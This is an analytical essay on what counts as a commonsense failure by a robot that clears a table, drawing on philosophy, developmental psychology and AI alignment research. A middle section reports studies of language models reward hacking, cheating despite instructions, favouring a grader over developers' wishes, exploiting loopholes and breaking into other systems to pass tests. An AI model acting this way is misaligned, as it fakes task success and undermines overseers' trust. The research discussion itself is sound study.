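Gunning (2018) lists three kinds of everyday knowledge in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, written for DARPA, the US military's research agency. They are a general understanding of how the physical world works, a basic understanding of human motives and behaviour, and the common facts "that an average adult possesses". If common sense includes the second kind, a rough idea of what people want, then a robot that aims only for an empty table might still lack some of it, because it might not know that owners like their plates clean.

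But that gap in its knowledge would not explain why the robot puts dirty plates away. If it aims only for an empty table, it will do so whether or not it knows what owners like. An agent can lack common sense and still fail for a different reason.

### A definition with three conditions

We can now say more exactly what a *commonsense failure* is. An agent's failure is one of common sense if:

1. the agent had the goal that it did not achieve;
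2. an ordinary person with that goal, in the agent's position, would have seen the problem;
3. the agent did not achieve the goal because it lacked the everyday knowledge that this person would have used, or had the knowledge and did not apply it.

The first condition follows from Hobbs and Gordon's axioms, which say that an agent can fail only at a goal it has. The second separates common sense from expertise. The third covers both knowledge the robot lacks, which Davis and Marcus emphasise, and knowledge it has but doesn't use, which concerns Brachman and Levesque.

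Each condition rules out a case that meets the other two. Suppose a robot puts dirty plates away because its designer rewarded it only for empty tables, and it knows nothing about washing up. An ordinary person would have seen that the plates were dirty and known to wash them, and the robot lacked that knowledge. But it never had the goal of clean dishes, so this case doesn't meet the first condition. If we taught it about washing up, it would still put the dirty plates away.

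Suppose a robot aims to wash a plate and put it away undamaged. Someone once mended the plate with a glue that dissolves in hot water, and the plate comes apart in the dishwasher. A ceramics restorer might have recognised the repair, but most adults would not have. The robot lacked expertise, and the second condition is not met.

A third robot sees the grease, takes the plate to the sink and drops it. It had the goal and used all the knowledge an ordinary person would have used, so it needs a better grip.

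The robot that mistakes greasy plates for clean ones is harder to classify. It is trying to put clean dishes away, and an ordinary person would have seen the grease. But the robot seems to lack good eyesight, and we don't say that a short-sighted person has no common sense. A short-sighted person who has just watched a family eat dinner, however, doesn't need to see the grease, because they know that plates are dirty after a meal. If the robot was in the room during dinner and still relied on its camera, it failed to apply that everyday fact, and its failure was one of common sense. If it arrived later and found a stack of plates that looked clean, the fault was in the camera.

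The first condition makes the verdict depend on how we describe the robot's goal. If the robot emptied the table in order to give the owner what the owner wanted, it had a further goal that it did not achieve, and all three conditions may be met. If it had no further goal, they are not all met. Two people could therefore agree about everything the robot did and knew, and still disagree about whether it lacked common sense. This is a drawback, but dropping the condition would be worse. We would then have to say that the lazy teenager lacked common sense, and we would try to correct a robot's goal by giving it more facts.

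### Could a capable machine misread an obvious wish?

Researchers have argued for years about a more extreme version of this problem. Someone tells a machine far more capable than any household robot to make people happy, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. They disagree about whether this would show a lack of intelligence, or whether the machine could do it while understanding perfectly well what the person meant.

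Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that the story is incoherent. A capable machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be inaccurate and it has to cut some searches short. When its programmers protest that the drip is not what they meant, they are giving it evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong. A machine that went ahead anyway would be treating its conclusion as infallible while knowing it was fallible. On this view, misreading an obvious wish is incompetence, and a machine with such a contradiction in its design could not be intelligent enough to be unstoppable.

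Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, gave the best-known reply in 2013, that the genie knows what you mean but doesn't care. A forum reply to Loosemore, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, makes a similar point about a machine that hears its programmers' protests, understands them and accepts that they now regard the goal they gave it as a mistake. The machine carries on anyway, because nobody built it to do what its programmers want.

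In terms of the three conditions, Loosemore assumes that the machine has the goal of doing what its programmers meant, and Bensinger denies it. The protest is evidence of what the programmers want, but it is evidence that the plan is wrong only if the machine is trying to do what they want.

Loosemore's argument is therefore stronger for robots that receive their goals in words than for robots that receive a reward function. If a reward function gives a robot a point for an empty table, the robot has nothing to misinterpret. But a robot whose owner tells it to "clear the table" has to work out what the words mean. If it is trying to do what its owner meant, it can fail by its own standard, and it should treat the owner's complaint as a correction. Robots with language-model planners receive their goals in words, but their training could still have taught them to respond to those words by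 aiming for something other than what the owner meant.

#### Reflecting on a goal

Could a sufficiently intelligent machine work out for itself that its goal was a poor one? Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon (2021) reply in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that this is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. *General* intelligence, the kind people have, includes the ability to step back from a task. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

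Müller and Cannon then imagine a machine that plays Go. People who worry about such machines expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off. A machine that realises this is already thinking about more than the board, so Müller and Cannon ask why it would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They think any line between these thoughts would be arbitrary.

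Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the machine could consider all of these thoughts without accepting them, because it would use its present goal to evaluate any other. A machine built to make paperclips would evaluate a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it would lead to more paperclips. Usually it would not, so the machine would keep its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as when a more powerful machine offers it a huge number of paperclips to switch.

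The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine could not recognise that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, only of making them until it found something worthier. By the same reasoning, if our robot washes the dishes as soon as the owner complains, it was never aiming *only* for an empty table. This idea is useful because it lets us treat a robot's response to correction as evidence about the goal it had before. But it also makes Häggström's claim hard to refute, since he could redescribe any apparent change of goal as the result of an earlier, more complicated goal.

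Müller and Cannon also consider a machine that sees what is right but has no motive to do it. They note that philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. Kant thought that moral insight brings motivation with it, and Hume denied this. The dishes example doesn't depend on who is right, because the robot only has to know what somebody else wants. People often know this without wanting to provide it, as a shopkeeper does with a thief.

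#### What language models changed

Much of this argument predates machines that could hold a conversation. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that OpenAI's GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic, because it generally does what people intend rather than what they literally say. One of those researchers, Nate Soares, had used the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* as a fairly realistic picture of AI. Mickey Mouse wants the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at a task like that.

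Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, replied that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the difficulty was getting the machine to prefer what people want. Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not share them. The question is fair, because a system that always did what people wanted would look the same whether it shared their preferences or only predicted them.

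In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes an argument similar to Barnett's. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o answered no, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. Thorstad thinks this illustrates how language models interpret a badly specified goal sensibly and weigh it against other aims.

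This is good evidence of what the model knows, but weaker evidence of how it would act, because it was answering a question about a plan and had no opportunity to carry it out. The goal also came from a sentence in the conversation, while the goals that worry Yudkowsky would come from training. Thorstad accepts that some badly specified rewards and some misgeneralised goals will escape notice, and argues only that nobody has shown they will be bad enough to cause a catastrophe. That leaves room for lesser failures, such as a robot filling a cupboard with dirty plates.

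### Evidence that knowledge and conduct come apart

Most of the evidence comes from software agents, some of whose failures look like failures of common sense. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, Davis and Marcus describe a test of AI agents on 175 office tasks, of which the best agent completed 24%. They wrote around the end of 2024, so the score is long out of date, but the examples are still instructive. One task asked for answers in a file whose name ended in ".docx". A person would have realised that this meant a Word document, but the agent wrote plain text into the file. If the agent was trying to produce a usable document, this case meets all three conditions.

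Another agent could not find the person it needed to ask on the office chat system, so it changed a different user's name to that person's name. Perhaps it did not understand that the renamed user was still the wrong person to ask. Or perhaps it was only trying to message a user with the right name, in which case it succeeded.

One way to tell these explanations apart is to remind the agent of what it seems to have overlooked. A reminder should help if the agent had the right goal but failed to apply what it knew, and may make little difference if it had a different goal.

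METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, did something like this in June 2025. It was studying *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by a method that nobody intended, and it added different requests to the same task. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the results:

| Added to the task | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
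| A request to stick to methods the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A request to take no shortcuts, because Alzheimer's researchers will use the result | 70% |

No request brought the rate below 70%. We should not read much into the differences between the rows, because all the figures are multiples of 5% and each might come from as few as 20 attempts. In that case, the gap between 80% and 95% would be only three attempts. Mentioning the designer's intentions clearly did not fix the problem, but we can't conclude that it made the model worse.

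*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* separately compared five models and found that OpenAI's o3 did this far more than the others, often even when instructed not to. Another language model judged the results, so some of the verdicts may be wrong.

These results do not prove that the models knew they were doing something unwanted. A model might read "do not cheat" and sincerely consider its trick clever engineering. Rogero cites evidence for both interpretations. In a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning, and Thaman suggests that models often present these exploits as legitimate problem-solving. That could be a sincere mistake about what people would accept. But during training, OpenAI models have also written "Let's hack" and proposed to "fudge" a test in their reasoning, which would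 be odd ways to describe a solution they believed was legitimate. Rogero also reports that models sometimes mention an instruction not to cheat in their reasoning and then cheat anyway, so in those cases they had not overlooked the instruction.

The problem persisted in 2026. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at one early set of programming tasks. In July, OpenAI models broke into other companies' systems, apparently to cheat on tests. Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models do this more often.

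An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, bears more directly on the dispute between Loosemore and Bensinger. The researchers trained o3 to hold specific beliefs about what its users and developers wanted and what the program grading its work would reward, then gave it tasks where the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as its original training progressed. Ignorance of what people wanted is a poor explanation, because the researchers had supplied that information.

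We should be careful about applying these results to kitchens, because a coding task often comes with an automatic test that the agent can inspect or tamper with, and a robot clearing a table usually has no such test. But a robot's planner may be a similar language model, and engineers may have trained it with rewards too. Such planners also seem to have the relevant everyday knowledge. The planner that broke "clean the kitchen" into steps included loading the dishwasher, though no one had mentioned it.

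If a robot with a planner like that puts greasy plates in the cupboard, it probably does have information about washing up. It may not have applied that information, perhaps because its camera missed the grease or because none of its permitted actions would clean a plate. Or its goal may have been to empty the table. But a robot that runs on a handwritten list of conditions may have no information about washing up, and its owner could be right to say that it has no common sense.

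## Establishing what the person intended

We need to know what the owner wanted before we can say that the robot failed by putting the dirty dishes in the cupboard. The owner only said "clear the table", which fits equally well with wanting clean dishes and with wanting, like the host, only to have the dirty ones out of sight.

### What the words leave out

"Logic and Conversation" (1975), by the philosopher Paul Grice, gives the standard account of how people mean more than they say. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful, and they work out what the speaker must have meant if the remark is to help. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but the driver can infer it because there would be little point in mentioning a closed one.

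Leahy and Siu list three of the maxims that Grice thought speakers follow. Speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, they say only what they believe and have evidence for, and they keep to what is relevant. An owner following the first maxim won't mention washing up if it seems obvious, so silence about washing is poor evidence that the owner doesn't care about it.

When an instruction doesn't fully specify what a person wants, a robot has to use something other than the words to work it out. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman tidying a room who asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" The robot has seen her put several books into a box, so it can infer that she wants all the books in the box and look for one on the sofa. Wan and colleagues trained a model to predict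 what the person wanted before choosing any actions. In a simulated household described in text, the model completed 64.5% of its test tasks on average and did better than models that chose actions directly from the instructions. But the method needs the person to have already started the job. An owner who gets up from dinner, says "clear the table" and leaves the room gives the robot much less evidence of what they want.

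Even a sincere and accurate statement of what somebody wants can leave out conditions. In "Specifying Desires" (2013), the philosopher Delia Graff Fara discusses Fiona, who wants to catch a fish. A poisoned minnow would not satisfy her, because she wants a fish that she can eat and that is big enough for a meal. Fara concludes that a report of a desire can be true even though it is less specific than the desire.

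A clear table therefore doesn't show that the robot gave the owner what they wanted, even if the owner wanted a clear table. Fiona can likewise catch a fish and not get what she wanted. Grice's maxims alone would not explain this, because they concern what speakers leave out for a listener's benefit, and Fiona's desire would be just as specific if she had never told anyone about it.

### Expectations that nobody states

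Leahy and Siu tried to list what people expect of each other without saying so. They looked for these expectations in research on infants, who are still forming them, and on neurodivergent people, who may not share them, and in law and the study of language. The table below lists seven of their fifteen entries and the groups for whom they think each may not hold. The last column applies each entry to the dishes.

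| Expectation | May not hold for | Applied to "clear the table" |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever nobody has forbidden is allowed | Non-Western societies | The robot may open the cupboard without asking |
| People give as much information as the listener needs, and no more | Neurodivergent people | The owner won't mention washing if it seems obvious |
| People say things that are relevant | Neurodivergent people | The owner means the table they have just eaten at |
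| Agents choose flexibly among ends and means | People who have difficulty understanding other minds | If the dishwasher is broken, the robot uses the sink |
| Agents react to social cues | People who have difficulty understanding other minds | The robot pauses if the owner gasps |
| Agents adjust their behaviour as conditions change | People who have difficulty understanding other minds | The robot leaves a plate if someone is still eating from it |
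| Agents move efficiently towards their goals | No group listed | The robot doesn't carry the plates round the garden |

Nothing in the list requires clean plates. The expectation of efficiency even favours the cupboard, which may be the quickest way to empty the table. Most of these expectations concern how an agent communicates or pursues a goal, so they help only once the robot knows roughly what the goal is. Leahy and Siu recognise that people also have expectations specific to each kind of work, which an outsider may be unable to list and an expert may not think to state. They recommend interviewing and observing people who do the work, but they had not yet tested whether their method leads to better robots.

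The first entry, that everything nobody has forbidden is allowed, would let a robot make any amount of noise near a sleeping baby. Leahy and Siu say that people hold these expectations unless there is an overriding reason, and the baby is presumably such a reason. A robot must therefore check for reasons like this before treating the owner's silence as permission.

### Comparing end states

Suppose that we have found out what the owner expected. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, propose a way to measure how far the result was from it. They describe a state of the world by listing the facts that are true in it. If *s*ᴴ is the final state the person expected and *s*ᴿ is the final state the robot reached, the *goal state divergence* is

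*s*ᴴ Δ *s*ᴿ

where Δ picks out the facts that are true in one of the two states but not in the other. If the two states match, the divergence is empty.

Five facts are enough to describe the kitchen. The owner in this table expected clean plates in the cupboard and a dry floor.

| | Table empty | Plates in cupboard | Plates by sink | Plates clean | Floor dry | Facts that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
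| What the owner expected | true | true | false | true | true | n/a |
| Dirty plates put away | true | true | false | false | true | 1 |
| Plates washed and put away, floor flooded | true | true | false | true | false | 1 |
| Plates washed and left by the sink | true | false | true | true | true | 2 |
| Plates washed in the bathtub and put away | true | true | false | true | true | 0 |
| Robot never starts | false | false | false | false | true | 3 |

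The robot that put dirty plates away diverged from what the person intended only in that the plates weren't clean. We can say precisely what went wrong without knowing what the robot was aiming for.

Knowing which facts differ is more useful than knowing how many do. Most owners would rather find clean plates by the sink than dirty ones in the cupboard, but the clean plates score worse because a plate in the wrong place makes two facts differ. If we deleted the column for the sink, the clean plates would score 1. The measure also gives a flooded floor the same weight as a greasy plate, and it would count a welcome surprise, such as a polished table, as another difference.

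Using the bathtub scores 0 because the measure doesn't depend on how the robot reached the final state. Sikes and colleagues point out that we can add facts that record the route. With a sixth fact, "the plates have been in the bathtub", the score would rise to 1. But someone has to think of the bathtub before they can add that fact.

Often the owner had no single end state in mind. Sikes and colleagues then calculate the largest and smallest divergence over all the plans that the person might expect and the robot might follow. Once the robot has finished, only the person's expectation is uncertain. If the owner would have expected either clean plates in the cupboard or dirty plates by the sink, dirty plates in the cupboard differ from the first by one fact and from the second by two. The smaller number is not zero, so the robot produced neither result the owner might have expected.

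"Expect" is also ambiguous, because it can mean *predict* or *require*. An owner who has lived with this robot for a month may predict that it will put the plates away dirty. If we enter that prediction in the top row, the divergence is empty, and the robot appears to have done nothing wrong. To judge whether the robot failed, we have to enter what the owner wanted.

Sikes and colleagues focus mainly on people who wrongly predict how a robot will do a task. In their example, a person in a greenhouse asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps. The person expects it to use a watering pail and doesn't know that it can use a hose. The robot uses the hose because that plan is more efficient, splashes the hot lamps, and starts a fire. Sikes and colleagues would prevent this by changing the greenhouse, for example by removing the hose. Their experiments measured how quickly a computer could find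 such changes in standard planning problems. They did not test whether anyone can write down a real person's expectations in the form these problems require.

### Checking a set of expectations

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, use a list of separate expectations instead of one expected end state. Each expectation has three parts:

*e* = ⟨*S*ₑ, *O*, *k*⟩

Here *S*ₑ is a set of states, *O* is a relation such as "=" or ">", and *k* is a number from 0 to 1. The expectation limits how often the robot is in those states. For a given policy, *x*(*s*) is how often the robot is in state *s*, with later visits counting for less. The policy meets the expectation when the sum of *x*(*s*) over *S*ₑ stands in the relation *O* to *k*. A policy is *expectation-aligned* if it meets every expectation on the list when the robot follows it in the real task, which may differ from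 the task the person imagines.

The owner's list might be:

- ⟨{clean plates in the cupboard}, >, 0⟩
- ⟨{dirty plates in the cupboard}, =, 0⟩
- ⟨{water on the kitchen floor}, =, 0⟩
- ⟨{plates in the bathtub}, =, 0⟩

The robot that put dirty plates away breaks the first two lines. The robot that used the bathtub breaks the fourth, even though the final scene is perfect, because the list covers every state the robot passes through. But a robot that put clean plates in the cupboard and then took them out again would satisfy the first line as written. The owner would need a number higher than 0 to rule this out.

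Mechergui and Sreedharan use this definition to say when a reward function is wrong. People choose a reward function because they believe a machine that maximises it will do what they expect. The reward function is *misspecified* if at least one of the machine's best policies under it breaks one of those expectations.

In one example, a machine can press one of two buttons. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but wrongly believes that the left button leads to it, when the right one does. If the supervisor gives 1 point for pressing left and 0 for pressing right, the machine presses left and ends up in the unsafe state. Reversing the points would get the machine to the safe state, but the supervisor would reject this reward function, believing that it leads to the unsafe one. If both buttons earn the same, the machine may press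 either. So no reward function that the supervisor would accept reliably gets the machine to the safe state.

This result depends on the fact that the supervisor can reward only the button presses. The reward function in the example scores actions, and the machine cannot act once it has reached an end state. If the supervisor could give a point for arriving in the safe state, the machine would press the right-hand button and the confusion would do no harm.

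Suppose an owner mistakes the left-hand cupboard for the dishwasher and tells the robot to put the dirty plates behind the left-hand door. The robot obeys, and the dirty plates end up in the cupboard. Reading the instruction more carefully would not have helped, because the owner did mean the left-hand door. If the owner had asked for clean plates instead, the mistake about the doors would not have mattered.

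Expectation alignment measures whether a robot met the listed expectations, but not whether the list is complete. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people may not mention states they think are impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table. The definition is also strict. One drop of water on the floor breaks the third line above, and a policy that breaks one trivial expectation counts as no more aligned than one that breaks them all.

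### Meeting the letter of a request

Both measures ignore the words of the request once we know what the person expected, but psychologists studying loopholes have found that ordinary people still give the words some weight. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, describe a mother who tells her child that she doesn't want to see anything on the floor when she comes back. She returns to find all the toys heaped on the bed.

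Bridgers and colleagues suggest that people look for loopholes when they don't want to do what someone asks but cannot easily refuse. They surveyed 260 parents about 425 children, and the parents reported that 60% of the children used loopholes or had in the past. One child, told to do some reading, read a single sentence. The habit typically began at five or six, peaked at seven or eight, and tapered off at nine or ten. Another series of studies, *Learning Loopholes*, found that children aged five to ten expect other children to use loopholes more when their goals conflict with those of the person making the request.

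Finding a loophole seems to spare a child some of the trouble that refusing would bring. Bridgers and colleagues asked 55 adults to read stories in which a child obeyed a parent, refused, or found a loophole, and to rate from 0 to 3 how much trouble the child would be in. The adults rated loopholes about 0.65 points lower than refusal, and thought the parents would find loopholes funnier than either refusal or obedience.

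In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment about adults, with 360 participants and a scale from 0 to 10. Half read everyday stories. In one, a man's housemate tells him not to bounce a ball in the kitchen, so he starts bouncing it in the living room. The other half read stories about moral wrongs. In one, a friend tells a man to put back a package he has taken from a neighbour's porch. He does, and takes a different one.

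| Stories | Trouble for a loophole, compared with complying | Trouble for a loophole, compared with refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 4.30 points more | 1.14 points less |
| Moral | 5.06 points more | 0.25 points less (not statistically significant) |

In the everyday stories, the ratings for complying and refusing were 5.44 points apart, and listeners who met only the letter of the request were rated about a fifth of the way from refusing to complying. In the moral stories, they were rated almost the same as listeners who refused. People seem to judge mainly by what the speaker wanted, with a little credit for doing what was literally asked. If they judged by the literal request, they would have rated loopholes much like compliance.

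Parece and colleagues also asked 150 people whether a loophole or an open refusal would cause more trouble. The results imply that people chose the loophole about 15% of the time in the everyday stories and 32% in the moral ones, so even in the moral stories they usually expected refusal to cause more trouble. A later version of *Skirting the Sacred* adds an experiment with 453 people on blame, permissibility and offence, which again found that a moral context made a difference.

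These ratings measure trouble, which is different from failure, so we should be careful about treating them as judgements of failure. Parece and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Hannikainen and others in which people considered acts that followed the letter of a law but defeated its purpose. People tended to say that these acts were blameworthy but didn't break the law. An observer might similarly agree that the robot did what the owner asked and still blame it for the result.

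The listeners in the loophole stories also knew what the speaker wanted. People may disapprove of them partly for acting in bad faith, which a robot that misread the request has not done. A robot that piles toys on a bed because it takes "the floor" literally leaves the bedroom in the same state as the child with the toys does, but only the child has used a loophole.

Some language models have behaved more like the child. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many of an object as possible but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some". Meta's Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. When Choi and colleagues asked it separately what the user wanted, it always answered more than one. Several other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually gave more than one.

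These models are now old, and the instructions gave them a reason to be stingy, which a household robot would not normally have. They also did not behave as we would expect people to. Llama was no more generous with 10,000 objects than with 10, or with cheap objects than with expensive ones. Choi and colleagues report that people's use of loopholes depends on whether the request comes from a boss, an equal or a subordinate, and they found no consistent pattern of this kind in the models. But the experiment does show that a machine that reads a request stingily has not necessarily misunderstood it.

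### Means the person never thought about

Suppose the robot washed the dishes in the bathtub, and the owner had never thought about where it would wash them. People can hold limits without thinking about them. For example, they want quiet near a sleeping baby even if they haven't thought about noise. But the owner may really have no view on where the dishes are washed, in which case the robot arguably contravened nothing. We need some way to tell these two cases apart.

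A natural test is whether the owner would have objected if told beforehand what the robot was about to do. The robot broke an unspoken limit if the owner would have said "not in there, that's where we wash the dog", but it did nothing against the owner's wishes if they would not have minded.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's software puts a similar question to the user before the machine acts. It uses the user's reward function to work out which states the user would not have expected a well-behaved machine to enter. If it cannot find a plan that avoids all of these states, it asks the user whether it must avoid particular ones. In simulated grids of up to 144 squares, it needed between about 1 and 14 questions on average. A comparison method that could not ask questions broke at least one expectation on average in almost every type of grid. However, the simulated user always knew the right answer,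 which real owners often don't.

The test is least reliable after something has gone wrong. Once the greenhouse has burned down, the gardener will probably say that of course they would have objected to the hose, though the day before they might have agreed that it would be quicker. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Knowing the outcome can also favour the robot. An owner admiring spotless plates may forget that they would have refused to let the plates near the bathtub. Evidence from before the event, such as what the owner said when a guest once tried the same thing, is better.

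The person's answer also depends on how much we tell them. A gardener may agree if told that the robot will use the hose, but will not if told that it will spray cold water near hot glass. Telling them too little can also make them object to something they want, as the supervisor who confused the buttons would object to the robot pressing the right-hand one. So the test should include the consequences of the robot's action.

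But telling people more can also change what they want. An owner who learns how much water the robot uses to wash four plates may decide that the plates should wait for a full dishwasher. The objection is sincere, but when the owner made the request, they wanted the plates washed that evening, so a robot that washed them did what they intended. Even asking a question can have this effect, because "Is it all right if I use the bathtub?" suggests that there may be something wrong with using it.

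The absence of an objection doesn't prove that someone got what they wanted, either. A tired owner might let the robot put dirty plates away, planning to deal with them in the morning, and still wish it had washed them. If the owner wanted clean plates that evening, being willing to put up with dirty ones doesn't change what they intended. The test therefore works better for means and side effects than for the goal itself.

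## Inferring the robot's goal from what it did

If the owner wanted clean plates that evening, the robot did not achieve the intended goal. We still don't know whether it tried to get them clean and failed, or was only trying to empty the table. Often the only evidence is what it did. People routinely infer goals from behaviour, and infants start doing so before they can talk.

### What infants expect of an agent

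Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed infants an animation of a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. Once the infants had lost interest, the barrier disappeared, and the small circle either made the same jump or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, which suggests that it surprised them more, even though the movement was familiar. Infants who had first seen the circle jump with no barrier in its way showed no such difference. Infants seem to expect an agent to take the most efficient route available to its goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, summarise later work in which infants who knew any two of the situation, the action and the goal could infer the third.

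Infants might do this without thinking about minds. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) gives two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only an outcome, while "it wanted to be on the other side" mentions a mental state. The paper argues that children start with the first kind of explanation and later extend it into the second. In the first kind, an action's efficiency depends on how the world really is, so it can't account for false beliefs, such as a robot mistaking greasy plates for clean ones.

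People can also infer a goal from a failed attempt. In a study the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff reported in 1995, 18-month-olds watched an adult try to pull a toy dumbbell apart and lose their grip each time. Most of the children pulled the toy apart when they were given it, though they had never seen it come apart. They were much less likely to do so after watching a mechanical device make the same slipping movements. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism* describes a version of the task in which an adult fails three times at each of three acts, such as dropping a string of beads into a cup, and then hands the objects to the child.

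Children attribute goals to some robots. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, a review, reports that infants as young as six and a half months could identify a humanoid robot's goals, though 17-month-olds followed a person's gaze more often than a robot's.

Our robot went straight to the cupboard, so our only evidence of its goal is the finished act. If it had first tugged at a jammed dishwasher, we would have good evidence that its goal was to wash the plates.

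### Working backwards from actions to goals

Baker and colleagues turned the expectation of efficiency into a calculation, which they call *inverse planning*. Planning starts from a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning starts from the actions and asks which goal would make them sensible. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

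The last term is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before we saw anything. The term before it is the probability of the actions if the agent had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we compute the product for every candidate goal and then scale the results to add up to 1.

To use the rule, we need to know how an agent with a given goal would act. Baker and colleagues assume that agents usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones:

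P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The value is what the agent can expect to gain from the action, minus its cost. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the best action, so we can treat it as a measure of competence. An agent with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always chooses the best action.

In a test of the method, 16 people watched animated "aliens" move through a maze towards one of three marked places. The film paused partway, and people rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. If an alien walked round a wall with a gap in it, people thought it less likely to be heading for the place the gap led to, but the same path round a solid wall did not lower their rating of that place. The actions an agent could have taken but didn't are therefore also evidence of its goal.

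Any such method can explain a route perfectly if it assumes enough intermediate goals. Someone who wanders slightly on the way home, for example, might have had an errand at every bend. Bayes' rule limits this because a complicated goal starts with a lower prior. In another experiment, 23 people saw aliens take detours and predicted their routes from new starting points. When the detours were long, or kept passing through the same place, people were convinced that the alien had meant to go there. A model that allowed for one such intermediate goal matched their predictions closely (a correlation of 0.96), while a model with only a single fixed goal had almost no correlation with them (−0.03).

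These experiments show how people infer goals, at least in mazes. The accuracy of their inferences depends on whether the agent plans the way the method assumes, and the experimenters told people to assume that the aliens were intelligent and had goals.

### The calculation for the dishes

Suppose the robot could have put the dirty plates in the cupboard, which loses it 3 points, or in the dishwasher, which loses it 5. It gains 10 points for reaching its goal, which is either "clear only" or "clear and washed". The cupboard achieves only the first goal, and the dishwasher achieves both.

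| Goal | Value of cupboard | Value of dishwasher | Chance of cupboard, β = 1 | Chance of cupboard, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Clear and washed | 0 − 3 = −3 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0.0003 | 0.31 |

Most people who ask for a clear table after dinner want clean plates, and we might expect the robot's designers to have aimed for that. So we give "clear and washed" a prior of 0.9 and "clear only" a prior of 0.1. Then we see the robot use the cupboard. If β is 1, the probability of "clear only" becomes

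(0.1 × 0.88) / (0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.0003) ≈ 0.997

A competent robot that wanted clean plates would almost never have used the cupboard, so one act is enough to overturn a strong prior. If β is 0.1, the same sum gives

(0.1 × 0.55) / (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.31) ≈ 0.16

This robot chooses badly so often that its use of the cupboard is only weak evidence about its goal. The two goals are equally probable when β is about 0.32. An observer who thinks the robot is competent will therefore conclude that it had the wrong goal, while one who thinks it is incompetent will conclude that it had the right goal but pursued it badly.

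The low value of β is plausible, because the robots that Nguyen and colleagues tested on improvised household tasks usually failed. But β measures only how well a robot chooses what to do. A robot with a high β could correctly choose to put the plates in the dishwasher and still drop them on the way because its grip is weak.

The result also depends on the prior. If we start by treating the goals as equally likely, the incompetent robot's use of the cupboard makes "clear only" 64% probable instead of 16%. If we set the prior for "clear and washed" at 0.9, we are assuming that robots usually aim for what people want, which is partly what we are trying to find out.

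Watching for longer helps if the robot's errors are random. At β = 0.1, seeing the robot use the cupboard ten evenings in a row would raise the probability of "clear only" from 0.16 to 0.97. A robot whose goal was clean plates but who made random errors would have used the dishwasher on some of those evenings.

The formula contains only β multiplied by value, so if we multiply all the values by ten and divide β by ten, every prediction stays the same. A robot that wants something strongly but chooses carelessly therefore looks just like one that wants it mildly and chooses carefully. A robot can also want clean plates and still usually put them in the cupboard. Suppose it values an empty table at 10 and clean plates at only 1 extra. The dishwasher takes 2 more units of effort than the cupboard, so the cupboard is worth 7 and the dishwasher 6, and at β = 1 the robot uses the cupboard 73% of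 the time.

### A false belief fits as well as a different goal

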